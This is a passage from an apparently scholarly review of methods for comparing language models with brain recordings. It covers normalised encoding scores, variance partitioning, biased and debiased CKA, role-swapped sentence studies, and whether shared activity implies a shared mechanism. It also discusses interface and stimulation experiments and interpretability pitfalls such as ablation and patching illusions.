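Dividing a raw correlation of 0.20 by a ceiling of 0.25 gives a normalised score of 0.80. Normalising makes noisy and clean datasets comparable, but it can make a weak prediction sound strong. The model here explains only 4% of the variance in the recording.

The ceiling also includes all activity that participants share, whether or not it reflects language processing. If activity rises at the start of a passage in every participant, that rise helps predict one participant's activity from another's. A feature that only marks the start of a passage can then come closer to the ceiling, although it contains no information about the text. A model that reaches the ceiling has matched what the participants share in that experiment, which may be much less than what their brains share when they understand language.

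### What variance partitioning controls for

Neither control shows whether a language model and a simpler set of features explain the same part of the brain's activity. Variance partitioning does, by fitting three regressions: one with features A, one with features B and one with both. If R² is the share of variance that a regression explains in held-out data, then

unique to A = R²(A and B) − R²(B),

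shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B).

Suppose that a language model explains 10% of the variance, sentence length and position explain 9%, and all three together explain 11%. The language model alone explains 2%, and the simple features can also explain the other 8%. As in the table above, the simple features therefore account for 80% of the language model's fit.

The result is sensitive to overfitting. If the combined regression reached only 10% because it had too many weights to estimate, the unique contribution would shrink to 1% and the simple features would seem to account for 90%. Hadidi and colleagues reduce this problem with banded ridge regression, which gives each set of features its own penalty so that a set of 1,600 coordinates does not mask the effect of a set with only a few. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* describes an alternative, which is to predict brain activity from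 the baseline first and then test whether the language model can predict the remainder.

Shared variance is brain activity that either of two sets of features could explain, so even a careful calculation of it can't show which set the brain response depends on. For example, longer sentences usually contain more ideas, so a response to the ideas will look like a response to length.

### Speech models and familiar features

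The same method gives a more favourable result when the comparison features describe language itself. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2026) studied Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM, three networks that process recorded speech instead of text. The study used data from 1,268 electrodes in the Podcast ECoG dataset and split the recording into contiguous parts.

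For comparison, they built six sets of interpretable features. Three describe the sound's strength at each frequency, its patterns of change, and whether anyone is speaking. The other three describe speech sounds, grammar and meaning. For the meaning features, they asked GPT-4 the same 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, once for the word alone and twice with a few seconds of preceding speech.

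The six sets together accounted for more than 95% of the variance that the speech models explained in the earliest layers, and more than 75% in the last layers. The remainder grew with layer depth and model size, and was largest in the superior temporal and inferior frontal gyri, which help process speech and language.

Shimizu and colleagues compare this with the findings on GPT-2 XL, but the two results have different implications. If sentence position explains a model's fit, the fit provides little evidence about how people understand language. When speech sounds, grammar and word meaning explain it instead, the model has learned categories that linguists already use, and the brain responds to something closely related to them. One of the six sets also relies on a large language model's answers, so not all of them are simple.

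No single layer held all the relevant information. HuBERT's first layer captured 90% of the brain-related variance of the sound spectrum, but this share fell to 61% in later layers, while the share for speech sounds rose to about 95%. Adding the six feature sets to the best layer of each model therefore improved the predictions. For Whisper, the average correlation rose from 0.073 to 0.085. Adding a second layer or a second speech model instead, with about as many extra coordinates, helped much less. These averages are low because most electrodes lie outside the areas that respond to speech. The best electrodes reached a correlation of about 0.7.

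### Two random datasets can look alike

Some researchers compare a brain with a model by measuring how similar each pair of stimuli is in the brain recording and in the model, then testing whether the two patterns of similarity agree. This avoids fitting a regression with thousands of adjustable weights, but it creates other problems.

A popular measure of this kind is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose that X holds the model's activations, with one row for each of n stimuli and one column per unit, and Y holds the brain responses to the same stimuli. After subtracting each column's average, the analyst computes two n × n tables of similarity, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Then

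CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

where the sums run over all pairs i, j, including each stimulus paired with itself. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional, and it is supposed to be near 0 if they are unrelated.

Now let X and Y contain independent random numbers with a variance of 1, and give both of them p columns. On the diagonal of each table, where a stimulus meets itself, the entries are close to p. Elsewhere they scatter around zero with a typical size of √p. In the top line, the off-diagonal products are as often negative as positive and roughly cancel, but the n diagonal products add up to np². Each sum in the bottom line is about np² + n²p. Therefore

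CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = 1 / (1 + n/p).

With 100 stimuli and 1,000 columns, two unrelated datasets score about 0.91. An fMRI experiment can easily have these proportions, because stimuli take time to present and a brain region contains many voxels.

The error also depends on the size of the region. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a more general formula for two datasets with different numbers of columns. By that formula, random data with the dimensions of a 1,000-unit layer and a 1,000-voxel region would score 0.91, but only 0.67 if the region had 100 voxels. A researcher could conclude that the layer corresponds to the larger region even if it corresponds to neither.

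The correction starts by setting the diagonals of both tables to zero. If r_i(K) is the sum of row i of the altered table and s(K) is the sum of all its entries, an unbiased estimate of how far the tables agree is

H(K, L) = [Σ K_ij L_ij + s(K)s(L) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ r_i(K) r_i(L) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The second and third terms replace the subtraction of column averages, so the analyst starts from uncentred data. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)), which averages zero for unrelated data.

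Murphy and colleagues used ordinary and debiased CKA to compare two image-recognition networks with fMRI and MEG recordings of people looking at pictures. They also shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. With ordinary CKA, the shuffled fMRI data scored almost as high as the real data, and the shuffled MEG data scored just as high. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data and for the real MEG data, and slightly positive for the real fMRI data. Ordinary CKA alone would therefore have given the impression of a clear match between the networks and the MEG data.

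### The measure can decide the conclusion

Ordinary CKA can even rise when the match gets worse. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise to a model's vectors or shuffling which texts belonged together raised ordinary CKA, while debiased CKA correctly reflected the loss of structure. The paper also measured whether each text has the same nearest neighbours in both systems, but found this measure sensitive to noise in small samples and to the number of neighbours.

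Noise can also hide a real match. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two systems that contain the same k-dimensional signal, one of which also has strong noise spread over many other dimensions. With P samples, CKA between them is at most about √(k/P), so it is especially likely to miss a match when the shared activity is low-dimensional. With two shared activity modes and 200 samples, CKA would be at most about 0.1, although a regression with enough data could recover both modes.

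When a recording covers only a sample of neurons, measures of alignment need to be corrected for bias from that sampling as well as from the limited number of stimuli. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the bias grows with the dimensionality of the activity, and derives an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling. Without this correction, a difference in dimensionality between two brain areas could look like a difference in how well each area matches a model.

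On language data, AlKhamissi and colleagues found that CKA gave a trained model about the same score whether it received the real text or random tokens, and gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones. Regression, as expected, gave higher scores for real text than for random tokens, and for trained models than for untrained ones. A researcher who relied on CKA could have concluded from the same recordings that training makes language models less like the brain.

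### Who did what to whom

A valid measure can still mislead if the stimuli make the task too easy. Most sentences in a story differ in their words, so a model can tell them apart without any information about how the words fit together. To remove this shortcut, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki wrote 108 sentences for *When word order matters* (2025, revised May 2026). The sentences form six sets of 18, and those within a set share most of their words. One set starts from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and includes a swapped version in which the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

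Thirty people read each sentence up to four times in a high-resolution fMRI scanner. The researchers used representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares patterns of similarity. For every pair of sentences, they calculated how similar the two brain responses were and how similar a model's two vectors were, then computed the rank correlation between the two lists of similarities. They excluded the diagonal, each sentence's similarity to itself, which inflates CKA.

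They compared four ways of representing a sentence. The first averages static word vectors and ignores word order. The second uses sentence vectors from five transformers. The third is a graph of the relations between concepts. The fourth is a hybrid that sorts the words by role, such as the one who acts and the thing acted on, and compares the word vectors within each role.

| Representation | Correlation with brain similarity, pairs within a set | Correlation with people's ratings, same pairs |
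|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of relations | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid with roles | 0.070 | 0.698 |

Over all 5,778 pairs, every representation correlated positively with brain responses, and transformers did no better than averaged word vectors. Differences between the representations appeared in the 918 pairs within a set. Brain responses to a sentence and its swapped version differed more than the shared words would suggest. The transformers gave such pairs a high similarity, about as high as for sentences with an added phrase or a single substitution, but the models with explicit roles did not.

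Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine words and structure into a representation of the whole sentence in the way the brain does. They stress that this does not mean transformers lack the information. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of sentence pairs, its ratings within a set correlated with people's ratings at 0.838, higher than any of the four representations. The hybrid model also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles.

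Both findings can be true because cosine similarity weights each direction by its share of the vectors' squared length. Suppose the vectors for a sentence and its swapped version are identical except along a few directions that encode roles. If the components along those directions make up 5% of each vector's squared length and have opposite signs in the two vectors, the cosine similarity is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90. The sentences look nearly the same by this measure, yet a regression that uses only those directions could tell them apart every time. This kind of measure may also miss the directions that predict brain activity, since they are not the largest ones either.

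It is unclear whether the similarities between brain responses in Fodor and colleagues' study mainly reflect meaning. Within a set of sentences, these similarities had almost no correlation with people's ratings of the sentences, which the researchers call surprising. They suspect that the two tasks differed too much, because the raters compared sentences side by side while the people in the scanner read one at a time. Long sentences also produced similar responses whatever they were about, and the graph model matched the visual cortex better than the language regions. The order of the four representations stayed the same when the researchers controlled for each of these effects, but the highest correlation is only 0.07.

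Results for single layers also depended on such controls. In Llama 3, the second and third layers matched the brain best at first. After the researchers removed similarities traceable to the visual cortex, the best match over all pairs moved to around layer 28. The match with the second and third layers therefore probably came from the length and appearance of the sentences.

An encoding model could test whether a few directions carry the roles. Researchers could fit a regression to five of the sentence sets and check whether it predicts how brain responses to swapped sentences differ in the sixth. If it did, the transformers would contain role information in a form that matches the brain, even though their overall similarities do not show it.

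## Would matching activity show a shared mechanism?

If an encoding model passed every test in the previous section, including contiguous splits, simple baselines and sentences that differ only in word order, then some directions in the residual stream would share linguistic information with brain activity. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how much such a match would reveal about how the brain processes language.

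### A shared code and its limits

*Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models and the brain use a similar kind of code. On their account, a language model represents grammar, meaning and context together, as directions in one high-dimensional space. It learns these directions by predicting words from context, without being given rules. When it writes "the keys to the cabinet were missing", with a plural verb, it follows a convention absorbed from many examples, which Nastase and colleagues distinguish from applying a symbolic rule.

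Nastase and colleagues then point to similar properties in the brain. Single neurons in language areas respond to mixtures of linguistic features, and their responses depend on context. Areas that respond to sentence structure also respond to word meaning. A linear map from a model's vectors can predict population activity for words not used to fit the map. From this, they conclude that both systems have converged on a similar format, a distributed population code, for solving the same learning problem.

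The article acknowledges that a successful encoding model does not, on its own, show that the brain has a similar architecture or algorithm, and that the two systems differ in their circuits, learning rules, objectives and training data. Yet its conclusion calls the success of language models "rooted in the same computational principles that govern biological brains". The evidence supports this only if "principles" means something as general as distributed coding and statistical learning.

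The evidence for a distributed format is stronger than the evidence against symbolic categories. Nastase and colleagues cite recordings of about 100 hours of conversation, in which the internal vectors of the speech model Whisper predicted brain activity much better than labels for speech sounds and parts of speech did. But a short list of labels is a weak baseline. Shimizu and colleagues built richer interpretable features, which accounted for most of the brain activity that speech models explained. A distributed code can also carry symbolic structure. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) tests for this by replacing a language model's vectors with approximations built from symbolic structures and checking whether the model still answers correctly. If it does, a distributed format does not by itself rule out symbols in the brain.

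In September 2026, Murphy replied that alignment between a model and the brain can constrain hypotheses about mechanism but does not identify a mechanism. An encoding score depends only on patterns of activity. Many different circuits can produce the same patterns, so the score supports all of them equally.

### Two circuits with the same activity

Consider two circuits that each contain two units, A and B. In circuit 1, each unit excites only itself. In circuit 2, each unit excites only the other, with the same strength:

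circuit 1: A(t+1) = 0.9 A(t), B(t+1) = 0.9 B(t)

circuit 2: A(t+1) = 0.9 B(t), B(t+1) = 0.9 A(t)

If every stimulus activates both units equally, they stay equal in both circuits and lose 10% of their activity at each step.

| Activity of (A, B) at the start | Circuit 1, one step later | Circuit 2, one step later |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), weak stimulus | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| (2, 2), strong stimulus | (1.8, 1.8) | (1.8, 1.8) |
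| (0, 1), after an experimenter silences A | (0, 0.9) | (0.9, 0) |

PCA finds a single mode in each circuit, with both units rising together, and the modes match perfectly. An encoding model would predict either circuit's activity from the other's without error. More stimuli of this kind would not reveal the wiring, even though the recording covers every unit and contains no noise. An experimenter would have to silence A to see it.

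Matching activity still constrains the mechanism, because recordings of the undisturbed system rule out many possibilities, such as a circuit whose activity halves at each step.

The fewer dimensions the activity spans, the less it constrains the wiring that could have produced it. A linear rule for 100 units has 10,000 weights. If the activity spans only 12 dimensions, the recordings determine how the rule acts on those 12 directions, which leaves 8,800 degrees of freedom in the weights. Two low-dimensional systems can therefore match closely even if their wiring is very different.

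The direction of the perturbation also matters. Raising A and lowering B would distinguish the two circuits, because the difference between A and B keeps its sign in circuit 1 and changes sign at every step in circuit 2. Raising A and B together would not, because the extra activity would fade by 10% per step in both circuits. A test of mechanism therefore has to change activity outside the shared mode as well as along it.

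Whether the two circuits share a mechanism depends on the level of description. Both hold a value that slowly fades, and for some purposes that is all a neuroscientist needs to know. The format that Nastase and colleagues describe is a similarity at about this level. A claim that the brain does something like attention is about the operations themselves, and it needs evidence from experiments that disturb the system.

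### Teaching neurons new patterns

Some of the best causal evidence about activity modes comes from brain-computer interfaces, which use a formula called a decoder to turn recorded neural activity into the movement of a cursor or robotic arm. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* explains that the decoder receives input only from the recorded neurons and completely defines how their activity moves the cursor. Researchers can therefore calculate which activity patterns would solve a task, then change the decoder so that the task requires different ones.

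Sadtler and colleagues (2014) recorded about 90 neural signals from the primary motor cortex in two macaques. They identified ten modes that described the population's usual activity and built a decoder that turned the strengths of those modes into cursor velocity. Once the monkeys could steer the cursor, the researchers changed the decoder in one of two ways.

A within-manifold change reassigned the modes, so that mode 1 might move the cursor as mode 4 had done before. The monkeys could still reach every target with their usual activity patterns, but they had to pair those patterns with different targets than before. An outside-manifold change reassigned the neurons, so that good control required combinations of activity that the population did not normally produce. The monkeys readily learned the first kind of change within a session, but learned the second much less well, and sometimes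 not at all.

If the modes were just a convenient summary and the neurons could vary freely, the monkeys should have learned both kinds of change about equally well. The result therefore supports the strong principle Humphries describes, that the modes reflect something real about the circuit. But the limit is not absolute, because in later work by some of the same researchers, monkeys produced new patterns after several days of gradual training.

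Wärnberg and Kumar (2019), in *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, offer an explanation based on wiring. The learnable connections in their simulated networks form a matrix

W = KΦ,

where the columns of K closely match the modes and Φ reads each mode's strength from the neurons' activity. If a matrix Q swaps or rotates the modes among themselves, K becomes KQ and Φ becomes QᵀΦ. The new connections are then

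KQQᵀΦ = KΦ = W,

so the network can reassign its modes without rewiring. The residual stream has a similar freedom under rotation. If a matrix P reassigns the neurons instead, the connections become PWPᵀ, which generally differs from W.

One test used networks of 1,000 spiking neurons with two modes. Swapping the modes produced connection strengths that correlated highly with the original ones, but exchanging the first 500 neurons with the last 500 produced a correlation close to zero.

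However, Wärnberg and Kumar built the networks so that local connections would produce the modes. Their simulations show that such wiring could explain the monkeys' difficulty, but the motor cortex might instead receive low-dimensional input from other areas. The interface experiment alone does not distinguish these explanations, just as matching activity did not distinguish the two small circuits.

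### Running activity backwards and pushing it off course

Sadtler and colleagues tested which patterns a population can produce, and Oby and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, tested whether it can produce them in a different order. Monkeys again moved a cursor by changing activity in the motor cortex. The population followed one path through its state space when the cursor moved from one target to another, and a different path when the cursor returned. The researchers then showed the monkeys this activity on the screen and challenged them to follow a natural path in reverse, but the monkeys could not do it.

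This result is relevant to the dispute about rotations in the motor cortex because a plot of undisturbed activity cannot show whether the order of states comes from the circuit or from a habit the animal could easily change. The monkeys' failure suggests that the circuit, including its usual inputs, restricts the order. But longer training might eventually overcome the restriction, as it did for patterns outside the manifold.

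There is no simple equivalent for the path through a transformer's layers. The architecture fixes the order of the layers, so the residual stream could not run backwards, whatever the model had learned.

Stimulation is more direct because it changes the neurons' activity instead of asking the animal to change it. As described earlier, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues pushed activity along and off a line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus. In *Discrete attractor dynamics underlies persistent activity in the frontal cortex* (2019), Inagaki and colleagues connected a similar test to specific actions. Mice had to remember for a short time which direction to lick. During this delay, activity in a frontal motor area moved towards one of two end points, one for each direction.

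When the researchers briefly shifted the activity with light, it usually returned to the end point it had been heading for. Occasionally it switched to the other one, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction. Both the activity after the disturbance and the mouse's behaviour fit the hypothesis of two attractors. By comparison, when Fernando and Guitchounts "teleported" a residual-stream vector in Llama, it returned only partway, and they did not connect this to a choice the model made.

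### Steering, ablation and patching

Researchers can disturb a language model far more precisely than a brain. They can steer it by adding a vector to the residual stream, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotion directions. They can ablate a component or direction by setting its value to zero or replacing it with an average. They can also patch the model by replacing part of its activity on one text with the corresponding activity on another.

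Each method can mislead. Suppose a direction always has a value between 4.9 and 5.1, and these small differences carry no information. Setting the value to zero may still damage the model, because later layers normally never receive a zero there. Replacing it with the average of 5 would do little harm. Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work showing that normally inactive backup components can take over when a researcher removes a component.

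Patching tests more specifically what information a part of a model's activity carries. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores part of its activity from that run, then inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the inserted part seems to carry the Eiffel Tower's location.

A researcher can also patch a single direction v and leave everything at right angles to it unchanged. If a is the model's activity on the first text and b its activity on the second, the patched activity is

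b + (v·a − v·b) v,

where v has length 1. This is the natural way to ask whether a model uses a particular residual-stream mode.

### A patch can succeed for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues show that a patch of this kind can change the model's answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. The problem arises when v combines two directions. One is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the two texts but has no effect on later parts of the model. The other is dormant, meaning that it would affect later parts if it changed, but it has the same value for both texts.

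In a two-number example, the first number is the position along the disconnected direction and the second is the position along the dormant one. The first text gives (2, 0) and the second gives (−2, 0). Later layers use only the second number, which is 0 for both texts, so this part of the model cannot cause the difference in their answers.

Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. The two texts differ along v by 2√2, and the patched activity is

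(−2, 0) + 2√2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 2).

The second number has risen from 0 to 2, although neither text produces a 2 there. Later layers respond, and the model's answer may change as the researcher hoped. Replacing both numbers together would give (2, 0), and the later layers would not respond.

Such directions are easy to find in a transformer's feed-forward networks. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each of these networks has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity don't affect the network's output. A search for a direction that changes the model's answer can combine one of these dimensions with a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem.

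*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a real example from a task where a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier work had concluded that one feed-forward layer contributed very little to the answer. Yet patching a single direction in that layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%.

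The same illusion can mislead researchers about where a model stores a fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the model's weights. Such an edit can make a model output a new fact even if it changes a layer that did not store the old one.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attributed the examples partly to how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested the directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* later gave some support to this caution, pointing out that patching the direction Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also has a larger effect than patching everything at the same site. A mismatch between the two patches is therefore a warning but does not prove that a direction is illusory.

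Checking that the patch is small does not solve the problem either. The patch in the example above would pass such a check, since its length is about 2.8 and the two texts differ by 4. A better check is to split the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that does not, then test whether the first part varies across ordinary texts.

Brain-computer interfaces provide a biological example of variation that doesn't affect behaviour. If ten modes control a cursor's velocity in two dimensions, activity can change in eight dimensions without affecting the cursor. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018) found that activity in these eight dimensions remained coupled to the activity that moved the cursor. A researcher who knew only the correlations could easily confuse the two kinds of activity.

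A similar illusion could arise in stimulation experiments. An electrode may change an animal's behaviour by driving cells into a pattern they never produce by themselves. The result would show that the site can influence behaviour, but not that the animal normally uses it that way.

### Do the brain-like parts of a model do the work?

If similarity to the brain identified the parts of a model that matter, removing those parts should make the model perform much worse. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues tested this in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), using puzzles such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. People solved 400 puzzles made of icons while the researchers recorded their eye movements and their electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. Seventeen language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters solved versions made of words or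 symbols.

The puzzles followed eight abstract patterns. The researchers measured how much each attention head's outputs differed between every pair of patterns, and compared these differences with those in the EEG. They separately measured how much patching each head's output into a run with a scrambled puzzle helped restore the correct answer.

The heads' causal effects were almost unrelated to their similarity to the EEG. The rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.017 across the models and never exceeded 0.077. The researchers then silenced more and more heads, starting with the highest-ranked on each score. Accuracy fell by up to 42.6 percentage points more than with random heads when they ranked heads by causal effect, and by up to 12.8 points more when they ranked them by similarity to the EEG.

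The first of these figures is high partly by design, since that ranking selects heads for their effect on the answer. The comparison with random heads is more informative. Silencing the brain-like heads did more damage than silencing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so the brain-like heads did matter somewhat.

Some brain-like heads attended mainly to the symbol that occurred only once, which people also tended to look at. But the model depended little on heads of this type to solve the puzzle. When Pinier and colleagues removed 800 of them from Llama 3.1 70B, its accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas the median accuracy after removing 800 random heads was below 50%.

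The low correlation between the two scores may also reflect noisy measurement. Eight patterns give only 28 pairs, and Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads. Even if the 28 differences were independent, about five heads would have a correlation above 0.56 with the EEG by chance. Some of the heads that look most brain-like may do so by chance, which would make any real link between similarity and causal importance look weaker.

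Other evidence, however, suggests that units and directions that resemble brain activity can affect a model's performance. Pinier and colleagues cite work by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who selected units in language models with a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas in people. Those units resembled brain activity and mattered for the models' performance. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study that steered ten models along directions they shared with fMRI responses, and reasoning accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points. Even so, resemblance alone is a poor guide to which parts of a model a task depends on.

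### Disturbing both systems

The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* argues that a brain score is rarely enough to explain why a model resembles the brain, and that researchers need to find the model's mechanisms and perturb them. Testing whether the brain shares a mechanism also requires perturbing the brain.

Such a test could use patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Researchers would give the patients and a language model the same sentences, then find a brain mode and a residual-stream mode whose strengths predict each other on new text. If both modes seemed to track who did what to whom, the researchers would shift the model's activity along its mode, within the range that ordinary sentences produce, and record how its answers to questions such as "Who brought the equipment?" changed.

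They would use these changes to predict, before stimulating anyone, which questions each patient would get wrong and how. During stimulation, they would record from other electrodes to check that brain activity had moved along the intended mode. They would also push both systems in other directions by the same amount, because a disturbance along the mode could not distinguish the two small circuits.

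One successful prediction would be weak evidence, because almost any strong disturbance makes people and models perform worse. The evidence would be much stronger if the model predicted the pattern of errors across many sentences and stimulation sites better than a simpler model based on word meanings. Even then, the result would support a shared mechanism only for the operation tested.

The main practical obstacle is controlling brain activity precisely. A researcher can move a residual-stream vector in any direction, but an electrode excites many nearby cells at once, so the resulting change in activity will rarely match a chosen mode.

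The closest experiment so far concerns vision. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used two macaques with electrode arrays in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps recognise objects. The monkeys looked at an image and chose which of two targets it matched. The researchers used models whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex, and placed a simulated electrode grid where the simulated responses best matched the monkeys' recordings. They tested stimulation in the models to choose promising sites and images, then stimulated the monkeys.

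The stimulation changed the monkeys' choices, and the model's predictions for individual sites correlated strongly with the changes. The experiment meets several requirements of a joint test, because the researchers disturbed both systems and compared specific effects on behaviour. But they matched recording sites instead of activity modes, and they used vision networks with a built-in spatial layout, which a language model's residual stream lacks.

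Studies of language have carried out only parts of the test. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes how researchers used a GPT-based encoding model to choose sentences that should strongly drive or suppress activity in the brain's language areas. The sentences had the predicted effects in new participants. This is a demanding test of prediction, but the researchers changed only what people read and did not disturb the processing itself, so circuits with different wiring could have produced the same results.

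Brain damage already provides a cruder disturbance. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compares the naming errors of people with aphasia with those of models such as LLaVA, which describes images in text, across more than 2.2 million naming attempts. It concludes that LLaVA, like people, has a stage in which words with related meanings compete. This competition could lead a person or the model to call a cat a dog.

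LLaVA produces pieces of written text, so it has no stage that assembles a word from speech sounds. A person whose sound assembly fails might say "cap" for "cat", but no disturbance inside LLaVA could cause that error through the same failure. A joint test of people and a text-based model therefore has to target operations that both could plausibly perform, such as choosing between related meanings.
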